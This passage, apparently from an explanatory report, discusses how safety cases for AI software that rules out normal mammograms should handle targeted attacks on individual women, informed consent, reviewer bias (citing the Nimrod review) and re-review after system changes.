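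An attack on one particular woman would stay within the limit of 5 cancers, even if it was almost certain to succeed and she died as a result. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim about individuals, for example that the gateway checks every file before the software can rule an exam out. A sample audit would be adequate evidence about a large attack, but not about an attack on one woman.

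The programme director also cannot fully accept that risk on the woman's behalf. The FDA advises manufacturers to pass a risk on to users, or if necessary to patients, only after assessing it and properly informing them. By the same reasoning, a programme should tell women before screening that software alone may report their mammogram as normal. It could offer a human reading to anyone who asks, but a woman who cannot judge the risk has not really accepted it just by not objecting.

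Safety cases can also go wrong because their writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. A screening programme would make a similar mistake if it treated the lack of known attacks as its main evidence. Someone who had no part in choosing the product should fill in the "strongest doubt" column, and should have enough time and access to test the answers.

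The safety case must also be updated when the system changes. A new model version requires another review of the third and sixth sub-claims, and a new X-ray machine or supplier connection requires another review of the second. The FDA's guidance adds that a weakness a penetration tester can exploit today will probably become easier for attackers to exploit over the product's life. The people who accept the remaining risks should therefore do so for a fixed period, such as a year, and rule-out should stop unless they renew that decision.
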